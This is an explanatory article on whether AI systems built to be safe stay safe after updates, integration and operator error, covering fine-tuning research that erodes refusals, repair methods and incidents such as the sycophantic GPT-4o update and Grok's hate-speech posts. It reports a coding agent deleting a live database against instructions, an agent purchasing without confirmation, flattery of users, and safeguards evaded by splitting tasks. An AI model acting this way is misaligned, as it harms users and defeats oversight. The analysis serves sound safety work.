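# Does an AI that is safe by design stay safe in operation? Updates, integration and human error

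## What does it mean for an AI to be safe by design?

An AI system is safe by design if its developers have built it so that it does not do specified harmful things when used under specified conditions. The idea is older than AI. For example, engineers design automatic train doors to stay shut while the train is moving, rather than relying on passengers not to open them. AI systems are harder to make safe this way because developers keep changing them after release, other companies connect them to their own software, and operators get tired, hurry and misread screens. Engineers disagree about how much of the original safety remains under these conditions, and several of the terms they use have both an everyday and a technical meaning.

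An AI model is a computer program that developers produce by training it on examples instead of writing out the rules it should follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review backed by 29 governments, describes today's models as networks of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, so changing them may change its behaviour in unintended ways. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one task, such as reading X-ray images. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, so it can take actions over many steps as well as write text.

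Most people use AI models only as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring and updates after release, and different companies may carry out different stages. For example, one firm's customer-service chatbot can run on another firm's model. The people who trained the model to behave well may then know very little about the system that uses it.

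Some researchers use "safe by design" more narrowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses the phrase for work on numerical bounds for how likely a behaviour is, like those that makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors provide. It also states that current methods cannot give strong assurances of this kind about the most capable models. The wider sense, which covers any design measure that prevents a stated harm under stated assumptions, fits the systems that people use.

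### Hazards, safety and reliability

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if other conditions are also present. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took water onto a car deck that had no dividing walls, and capsized, killing 193 people. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson notes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that a few years earlier a sister ship had sailed between the same ports with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. Sailing with open doors was the hazard, but speed and shallow water were also needed to cause the disaster.

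*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's definition of a hazard to AI. A state is a hazard if it would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings, even if the current surroundings are mild. A shipbuilder can control the ship's doors but not the depth of the sea, so it makes sense to keep the ship out of the dangerous state rather than rely on the water being safe.

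A safety property is a rule, derived from a hazard, about what a system must never do or must always do to avoid harm. Leveson gives two for automatic train doors. They must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, and they must open anywhere in an emergency evacuation. If a fire forces an evacuation in a tunnel, the two rules conflict. Somebody has to decide in advance which one takes priority, and that decision can be wrong even if every door works perfectly.

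A system can be reliable without being safe. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a thing meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and landing software both met their requirements. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced stray signals, as expected. The engineers who wrote the software had learned from others on the project that such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed.

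The Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Safety* uses another of Leveson's examples, a tank of flammable gas, to show that a system can be safe without being reliable. Thicker walls make the tank burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A tank with thinner, less reliable walls and a valve that releases gas when the pressure climbs can be safer. The chapter therefore advises treating any trained model as an unreliable part, expecting it to make mistakes, and asking what happens when it does.

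Some researchers separate safety from reliability less strictly, though the disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) count safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, and use the word to mean that failures do only limited harm. They still leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

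The ferry also shows why engineers rarely consider only the machine. An assistant boatswain should have closed the doors, but he was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, who normally stayed to make sure, had returned to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light showing their position. A socio-technical system is the technology together with the people, procedures and organisations that build and run it, and the ferry's safety that day depended on all of them. An operator of an AI system is a person or organisation that sets up, runs or supervises it after it is built. The company that configures a chatbot is an operator, and so is the employee who reviews its decisions.

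### The full form of a safety claim

If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would say that the brakes failed. Leveson uses the case to show that failure only has a meaning relative to requirements and assumed conditions. The same goes for safety. "This system is safe" is an abbreviation, and the full sentence runs:

> System S never does H, provided that assumptions A hold.

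S is one specific system: a model with particular weights, its instructions, its tools and the software around it. H is the behaviour that the safety property forbids. A is a list of conditions outside the design that the property depends on, such as the test machine having no internet access. The claim is that if A holds, S will not do H. If any of these conditions fails, the claim may still be true, but nothing follows from it about whether S will do H.

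Hardly anyone can justify a literal "never" for a trained model. One reason, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), is that nobody knows how to specify precisely, for a computer, what it takes for an image to contain a car, so engineers have to rely on tests, which cover only a sample of what can happen. Older industries also work with rates. The American aviation regulator's target, as Rabanser and colleagues report it, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In most safety claims, "never" therefore means "so seldom that people accept the remaining risk". A literal "never" is achievable where H is simple and ordinary program code can check it.

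*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives reliability claims nearly the same form. It argues that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence, which counts only while those conditions stay materially the same. Once an AI system is in service, such a claim can fail in three ways.

The first is an update, which changes S. When a developer fine-tunes the model, swaps it for a newer one or rewrites its instructions, the running system is no longer the one that passed the tests. It may be just as safe, or safer, but the old evidence came from a different system. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest the parts it affects. They extend the rule to systems that alter their own weights as they gain experience, where S changes without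 a developer changing it.

Integration leaves S unchanged but makes A false by connecting S to other things. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated repair procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part appears to have failed. The Mars lander is another example. Its software relied on the assumption that a signal from the legs meant the lander had touched down, which was not true on that spacecraft.

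In operation, people can break the safety argument's assumptions (A) or fail at a task the design gave them. An engineer might open a network connection that the argument had ruled out, or a supervisor who should stop bad actions might be looking at something else. Dobbe, following Leveson, treats operator error as a product of the operator's working environment. The boatswain, for example, slept through his task, but a designer had also left the wheelhouse without a light to show that it hadn't been done.

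These failures need different remedies. After an update, testing the new S again may reveal the problem. After a bad integration or an operator's mistake, harm can occur even though S is unchanged and the claim about it is still true. More tests of S alone would not reveal the problem, so someone has to monitor A. Designers can try to automate this monitoring. The National Academies describe a driver-assistance system meant only for freeways, daylight and good weather, which could use satellite positioning and a camera to check for these conditions and refuse to operate outside them. If the camera check is itself a trained model, however, it will also make errors, so relying on it requires further assumptions.

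The borders between the three are partly a matter of choice. Adding "nobody has changed S" to A would make every update a broken assumption. S could also be defined so broadly that a new connection counts as a change to it, and whether safety belongs to the model or to the whole system is still disputed.

### What designers rely on

The safeguard closest to the model is its trained behaviour. Developers reward the model for answers that human raters approve of, then attack it with trick requests and train it to resist them. As a result, well-known chatbots refuse most harmful requests, but many attacks still succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one public effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. It also cites findings that chatbots are more likely to do harm in languages that are scarce in their training data. Trained behaviour depends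 on requests in use resembling those in training. It is also stored in the model's weights, so any later change to them can weaken it.

Filters are separate programs that inspect a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates them as very effective against accidents and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. They depend on all traffic passing through them and on the harm being visible in the piece they inspect. The second condition fails when a user splits a dangerous task into steps that each look harmless.

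Limits on permissions, by contrast, do not depend on the model behaving well. An agent that has no right to delete a database cannot delete it, whatever text it produces. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. The computer enforces permissions whether or not the model follows its instructions. Pan and colleagues recommend spelling out an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while giving it no more authority than an untrusted computer account, with checks that the agent cannot waive. Restricting permissions can make an agent less useful, because it needs some permissions to act in the world. The protection also depends on the permissions being set correctly and on no other route leading to the same action.

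Designers can also try to prove mathematically that a system has a given property. Such proofs currently do not scale to large models, and the textbook chapter *Safety* warns that accidents can still happen if the assumptions about the environment are wrong. In practice, developers combine several of these measures in the hope that if one fails, another will work.

### An assistant that pays refunds

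In a hypothetical example, an online shop sets up a customer-service assistant. It rents a model from an AI company, gives it written instructions, and connects it to the order records and a payment service, which makes it an agent. The shop wants one safety property, which is that the assistant never pays a refund above 100 euros without a person's approval. Real agents have broken such rules. Rabanser and colleagues list a case in which an OpenAI agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

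The shop uses several safeguards at once. It instructs the model to ask a supervisor about large refunds, and has tested that the model does so. A small program, the limit check, sits between the model and the payment service. It compares each amount with 100 and holds anything larger until it finds an approval mark. The assistant has no permission to reach the payment service directly. The limit check is a few lines of ordinary code, so a programmer could prove that no single payment above the limit gets through without an approval mark. All this depends on at least six assumptions.

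| Assumption | Event that makes it false | Way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company keeps supplying the model version that the shop tested, which always paid a refund in one piece | A new version pays a 250-euro refund in three parts, each below the limit | Update |
| Every refund goes through the limit check | A colleague adds a tool that pays refunds as gift vouchers and bypasses the check | Integration |
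| Amounts reach the check in euros | The shop opens a British branch, and 95 pounds, worth more than 100 euros, passes as 95 | Integration |
| Only a person can set the approval mark | An administrator lends the assistant a staff login for reading order notes, and the login can also approve refunds | Operation |
| The limit in the check stands at 100 | A tester raises it to 1,000 for a trial and forgets to change it back | Operation |
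| The supervisor reads a request before approving it | A supervisor with 300 requests a day clicks "approve" on all of them | Operation |

In every row except the first, the model is the one the shop tested. The limit check's code is the same in all rows and has no bugs.

The case of the tired supervisor is unusual because the property holds. A person approved each refund, but the shop loses money anyway. Engineers would describe this using the distinction between verification and validation. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explains verification with the question "did I build the system right?" and validation with "did I build the right system?" The refund assistant would pass verification but fail validation, because the shop wanted somebody's judgement and the property it wrote down requires only a click.

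## Does safety training survive when a model is retrained or compressed?

Retraining a model often weakens its safety training, even when the new data is harmless. The effect varies so much between models and tasks that the only way to know it is to test the retrained model. Sometimes safety doesn't change, and sometimes it improves. Compression, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, also changes its weights, so it may affect safety too.

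The usual measure of whether safety training survives is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. A safety regression is a loss of safe behaviour from one version of a system to the next, and its most common sign is a falling refusal rate. Retraining affects only what the model has learned, so the limit check in the refund example would keep working, but the assistant might stop asking a supervisor about large refunds.

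Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, then sent the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got the worst score on 31.8% of the requests. The rate for the unmodified model was 1.8%, but it was tested with different background instructions, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

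Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others, in both models and with every harmless data set. Training in larger steps weakened safety further. Qi and colleagues also tried mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data. With 250 examples the rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 it was still 22.1%, and no mixture fully restored a model's original safety.

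### Harmless training in newer models

Both of those models are now obsolete, but the effect persists in newer ones. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing such losses, in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They fine-tuned four small models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on up to five kinds of harmless data, using the same settings and one pass through the data each time. They averaged each model's refusal rate over seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The table gives the changes in percentage points.

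| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before, and one did not change. Training on code cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 78.1% to 13.6% but barely changed that of Qwen3-4B, so a developer cannot judge the risk from the subject of the data. But each figure comes from a single run. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up shifted safety scores by surprising amounts.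 Differences of two or three points in the table may therefore mean nothing, though one of 60 points is harder to dismiss.

Results are more mixed for models that people use in practice. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) ran general and specialised safety tests on 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. They found large changes after fine-tuning, and a model would frequently improve on one test and get worse on another. They argue that regulators and companies who rely on tests of the original model wrongly assume that its safety stays the same after fine-tuning.

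*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts as controllers for a robot that attends to patients. Seven of the medical models committed fewer safety violations than their counterparts, the number expected by chance. In the MedGemma family, the small medical model was worse than its counterpart and the large one was better.

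Nearly every model in the SafeTune experiment got worse, while the results for published models are mixed. This may be partly because Seth and colleagues used one training recipe and measured only refusals of harmful requests. Published models come from many developers, some of whom may have added their own safety examples, and Khan and colleagues used a wider range of tests.

Fine-tuning a model for customer service, the refund assistant's setting, can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking-support service. On average, the share of harmful requests the models clearly and strongly refused fell from 42.6% to single digits. The drop was largest when the messages still contained customers' personal details.

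### A credit-risk assistant

An average over general benchmarks can also miss the harm that matters most in a particular job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to make an assistant for judging credit risk. Its decision-quality score rose from 0.341 to 0.524. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, which a developer might accept in exchange for a better product.

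The team then tried prompts that encouraged unfair lending, for instance by inviting the assistant to consider an applicant's sex or religion. The assistant refused none of them, and in 95.8% of its answers it used such a characteristic to justify its decision. A bank that had run only the general tests would have deployed the assistant believing that its safety had fallen by four points.

The model lacked a working safeguard even before fine-tuning, when it refused only 8.3% of these prompts and gave biased justifications in 66.7% of its answers. All the fair-lending percentages are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests a test of 24 prompts. If so, the fine-tuned model refused two fewer prompts and gave seven more biased answers. The original model was already unfit for the job and fine-tuning probably made it worse, but the general tests revealed neither problem.

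Seth and colleagues repaired the model by first correcting its weights and then adjusting its internal signals while it ran. General refusals rose to 97.5%, higher than before any fine-tuning. But biased justifications, which a test of general refusals would miss, still appeared in 83.3% of answers to the fair-lending prompts, well above the original 66.7%.

### Tests that give different answers

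A safety benchmark has two parts, the questions and a way of judging the answers, and changing either can reverse the result. One of Seth and colleagues' medical models refused 79.5% of harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark but 22.1% on AdvBench. Some of that gap may come from the judging. A trained model judges the HarmBench answers, while the AdvBench score depends on whether an answer opens with a standard refusal phrase, so a refusal in unusual words can count as compliance. No fixed correction would make the two scores comparable, because another of their medical models scored higher on AdvBench than on HarmBench.

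In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that safety tests can mistake a loss of conversational ability for a loss of safety. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless data sets and tested them on 1,840 safety questions. One data set consisted of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers, and models trained on it sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, a model that developers use to detect unsafe content, classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful information. For one Qwen model, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% after this training, but much of that rise reflects an inability to hold a conversation.

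The choice of judge also affects the results when the answers make sense. A model can respond to a dangerous question with general information and a warning, which one judge counts as compliance and another as safe. During training, the smallest model in the study gave harmful answers less often but complied more often. The results also depended on the choice of questions. After training on school maths, an 8-billion-weight Llama model looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. In most of these experiments, safety got worse in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why.

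*Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports several checks on whether the whole effect is an artefact of broken models producing strange text that automatic judges misread. The checks used the rate at which a guard model flagged answers in Korean. The model did get worse at its own task in the first fine-tune, so general damage was possible. To test this, the researchers made random changes to the weights that were as large as those from fine-tuning. These produced no detectable rise in flagged answers, whereas fine-tuning had raised the rate by 14.1 points. The researchers also trained a model to summarise news, and its rate rose by 4.5 points even though it became clearly better at summarising.

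These checks are exploratory, and a guard model can make other mistakes, but they make it hard to attribute every loss of safety to general damage to the model. The evidence still supports the modest claim that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety, although any single figure for the loss depends heavily on the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring whether the answers are coherent, and rewriting safety questions in the format of the model's actual job.

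### Explanations of the loss

Researchers disagree about why training a model on school maths or news summaries would affect whether it refuses harmful requests. One explanation is geometric. A model with three billion weights is a point in a space of three billion dimensions, and training moves the point. Safety seems to depend on movement in relatively few directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which safety collapsed when a particular 3% of the weights were deleted, while deleting a random 3% had almost no effect.

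Suppose safety depends on 1,000 directions out of three billion. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, only about one part in three million of the movement (measured by its squared length) would fall in those 1,000 directions. On this reasoning, unrelated training should be almost harmless, and a developer could make it safer still by removing the part of the change that lies in those directions. Several repair methods do this.

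Springer and colleagues argue that such avoidance gives false reassurance. Fine-tuning isn't random, and it doesn't move in a straight line. Let g be the gradient, the direction in which the error on the new task rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, and after a short time t the total movement is approximately

> −t·g + ½t²·(∇g)g

The first term describes a straight path, and the second describes how that path bends because the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if the straight path avoids every sensitive direction, the bend may lead into one.

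The distance moved into the sensitive directions then grows with t². Near the starting point, the loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, and so with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the loss of safety by 16. This could explain why safety sometimes seems to hold for a while and then drop suddenly. It also means that a developer can learn little about later training steps by checking the direction of the first few.

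The loss of safety that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only under conditions that real models may not meet. They assume that the original model is perfectly trained for safety, though they say this assumption can be weakened, and that the training path bends towards a sensitive direction. They prove that safety then declines early in training. They did not measure the bend in real models because doing so would take too much computation.

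Their experiments support part of the theory. In two small models, safety appeared to depend on a few directions. When they retrained all the weights, their measure of overlap with those directions separated most of the dangerous data sets from the benign ones. The measure did not clearly predict the results of LoRA, a very common method that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also state that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but their results include exceptions. After LoRA training on the same 100 maths problems, a Qwen model's harm score rose from 1.24 to 3.63 on a scale of 1 to 5, while a Llama model's went from 1.11 to 1.10.

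The idea of separate safety directions also has critics. Seth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ponkshe and others, who found that changes affecting safety cannot be cleanly separated from those affecting ability. If that is right, fine-tuning cannot avoid the sensitive directions without losing some of its intended benefit.

A second explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and each one depends on those before it, so a reply that begins with "I can't help with that" usually continues as a refusal. The replies in harmless training examples nearly always begin by helping, so they would teach the model a different opening. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes a defence based on this idea, which limits how far fine-tuning can change the first words of a reply, and reports that safety training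 lasts longer as a result.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the loss of safety after fine-tuning to the later layers of the network, which turn an internal assessment into words. It argues that the model still detects a harmful request, but that this detection no longer leads to a refusal. The paper also disputes a popular theory that a few unusual training examples cause most of the loss, since safety broke down to a comparable degree without them.

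Independent evidence fits this account fairly well. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that a model's internal signals changed very little after fine-tuning, with similarity above 0.988 on a scale where 1 means identical. For code and finance, the changes were mostly in the last layers. Seth and colleagues also traced the credit-risk assistant's problem mainly to later layers. If the model still recognizes harm, a fairly small correction might restore its refusals, which would help explain why some repairs take only seconds.

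### Compression

Compression, unlike fine-tuning, changes a model's weights only as a side effect of making the model smaller. The most common form is quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. Another form, pruning, deletes weights that seem to contribute little.

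Developers usually check a compressed model by confirming that it still answers ordinary questions well, but that doesn't show that it is still safe. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and compression makes the model comply with half of the harmful requests it used to refuse. Its answers to 99.95% of requests are as good as before, so a test of ordinary quality would not detect the change.

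Fine-tuning can make a model less safe while barely changing its quality. Seth and colleagues trained a Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, while its refusal rate on HarmBench dropped from 87.0% to 57.5%. Springer and colleagues explain mathematically that the loss of safety depends on how much the model's answers change on safety-related requests, which may be very different from the requests in a quality test.

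Mild quantization may harm safety less than fine-tuning does. Rounding errors resemble random changes more than deliberate training does, and the random changes reported in *Lost in Refusal* did not make the model measurably less safe. But rounding to very few values can produce large errors, and those errors are not truly random. Some quantization methods also choose how to round by checking the model's answers on a sample of ordinary text. If the sample contains no harmful requests, the procedure does nothing to protect refusals.

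Pruning has a similar weakness. Researchers deliberately chose the 3% of weights whose deletion caused a collapse, so the result shows a worst case and is weak evidence about typical pruning. But a pruning method that keeps only the weights that matter for ordinary tasks could delete some of the same ones by accident. The problem is familiar enough that the SafeTune catalogue includes two repair methods for quantized models. Fine-tuning and compression each change a model, so a developer who does both should test the final version that customers will use.

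### Repairs

Seth and colleagues sort the repairs into four groups, which differ in what the developer needs. A weight patch corrects a finished model by adding back the difference between a safety-trained model and an ordinary one, which takes seconds but requires copies of both. Constrained fine-tuning builds protection into the training, so only someone who controls the training can use it. Unlearning uses examples of harmful answers to train the finished model away from them. Steering adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights.

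Their comparison of the first three gives the following refusal rates.

| Model and training data | Original | After fine-tuning | Weight patch | Constrained fine-tuning | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
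| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

These results are encouraging, but they come from the best method in each group. Seven other forms of constrained fine-tuning barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not carry over from one family of models to another. A refusal rate above the original model's can also mean that the model has started refusing harmless requests. The average over these seven benchmarks does not measure this, and a model that refused everything would score 100%.

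Some repairs damage the model's usefulness. One unlearning-style method, SCRUB, reduced a model's score on school maths problems to zero. In the medical example, a weight patch at full strength left the model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and getting 20.7% of the medical questions right, so it was worse at both. A gentler version of the patch raised refusals from 57.5% to 72.0% with almost no loss of medical knowledge. The best patch in that test also reached 72.0%, still well short of the original 87.0%, with a slightly higher medical score.

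How preserving safety affects accuracy also depends on the model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which pulls fine-tuned changes back towards directions associated with safety. Compared with ordinary LoRA, it made a 4-billion-weight Qwen model more accurate and less harmful on school maths, but made an 8-billion-weight Qwen model less accurate and more harmful on science questions. The Llama models generally became less harmful but lost some accuracy. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) describes a different method, selecting training examples with fewer side effects. This also reduced medical accuracy somewhat, because most of the examples that taught medicine also affected the behaviour the method was meant to protect.

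Studies disagree most sharply about a defence called Vaccine. Seth and colleagues name it in their account of the most successful constrained fine-tuning, which raised the legal model's refusal rate to 93.6% without reducing its measured legal knowledge. But *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that after medical fine-tuning with Vaccine, 99% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 14% after fine-tuning with no defence. In finance, the figures were 94% and 81%.

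The two results are hard to compare. Seth and colleagues list "SafeGrad/Vaccine" as a single entry, but the corresponding column of their results is labelled only "SafeGrad". SafeGrad is a separate method that corrects the training steps themselves, so the good figures may not be for Vaccine. The two teams also used different data and measures of safety.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) designed *Vaccine* for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, some of which might be harmful. During the safety training that precedes fine-tuning, it disturbs the model's internal signals to imitate the effect of harmful examples, so that the model learns to withstand them. According to *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, Vaccine failed because there were no such examples, and with only harmless data the disturbance pushes the model towards harmful behaviour. A defence against malicious customers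 may therefore be a poor choice for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on ordinary medical records.

That explanation is plausible but needs an independent test, because the same paper proposes a competing method. That method keeps the model's answers close to those of a frozen copy of the original, and attacks succeeded 2% to 4% of the time after fine-tuning in code, finance and medicine, compared with 4.5% before. To settle whether Vaccine helps, both teams would need to test it alone, on the same harmless data and at the stage its designers intended. Until then, a developer who uses Vaccine on harmless data should compare the result with a model fine-tuned without it, because the defence itself may make the model less safe.

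## Why do harmful updates to live AI services pass their tests?

A harmful update can pass every test if none of the tests measures the behaviour it damages. Other harmful updates are never tested for safety, because they change ordinary code and the company tests only new models. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each published accounts of updates that went wrong. By contrast, OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 after its tests found a problem.

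### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour, called sycophancy, is most dangerous when people want advice about their health or their lives, and OpenAI admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for such advice. Its assumption about how people used the system had therefore become false before the update.

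An update of this kind combines many small changes. OpenAI's developers test them separately, merge them into one model and then evaluate the result. The model is first trained to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. The developers choose how much weight each signal gets, which shapes the model's behaviour.

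The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs signal probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

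A made-up example shows how separate tests can miss this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 1.2 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 1.8 points after one change and by 0.6 after two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6 and training starts to favour it. A developer who tested the changes singly and in pairs would have seen the honest answer score higher every time. OpenAI's account gives no measurements of what each real change contributed, so the actual mechanism may have been more complicated.

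OpenAI also tested the finished model, so the combination doesn't explain why the update passed. Results from automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality were generally good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

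OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the comparison relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had helped to train the model. If people reward flattery, their feedback trains the model to flatter and then raises the flattering model's score in the test. This is close to what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together for the same reason.

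The only warning came from experts who chat with each new model before release. Some of them had indicated that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh that vague impression against good scores and satisfied users. It launched the update, and later described that as the wrong call. The good scores were not a reason to overrule the testers, because no score measured what was bothering them. Still, the decision was harder than it looks now, since vague doubts from experts could also delay a lot of harmless updates.

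OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It began the roll-out on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

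### Grok's retired instructions

The fault in GPT-4o came from training, but a change to ordinary code was enough to cause one in Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, brought back instructions the company had retired but not deleted. They stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot.

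xAI's engineers looked for the cause with ablations, experiments in which they remove one piece at a time and check whether the fault disappears. They traced it to a few lines. One told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and stay engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, reflecting the tone meant writing more hate speech.

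The posts may instead have resulted from a change to Grok's public instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had edited the instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The timing fits xAI's account somewhat better, since the worst posts came within a day of the code change. But the weekend's edits may have contributed, and xAI has an interest in blaming old code instead of a deliberate decision.

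Grok's instructions had already caused problems twice that year. In February, an employee told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI reversed the change after users noticed. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt, and promised to publish its prompts and prevent employees from editing them without review.

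That promise addressed the fault in May but would not necessarily have prevented the one in July. A reviewer who checks only edits to the prompt would not see a change elsewhere that adds old text to what the model receives. To catch such a change, xAI would have had to check the complete instructions that reached the model, or test Grok's replies after changes to the surrounding code.

### Faults in the software around Claude

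Anthropic has published two accounts of similar problems with its Claude models. Both concern the quality of answers, not safety, but they show that a change affecting only some users can be hard to notice.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes worse answers in August and early September 2025 to three separate infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked poorer responses more often than it should have. Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had persisted and become more frequent. According to its *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had put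 a remedy in place for each bug by 12 September.

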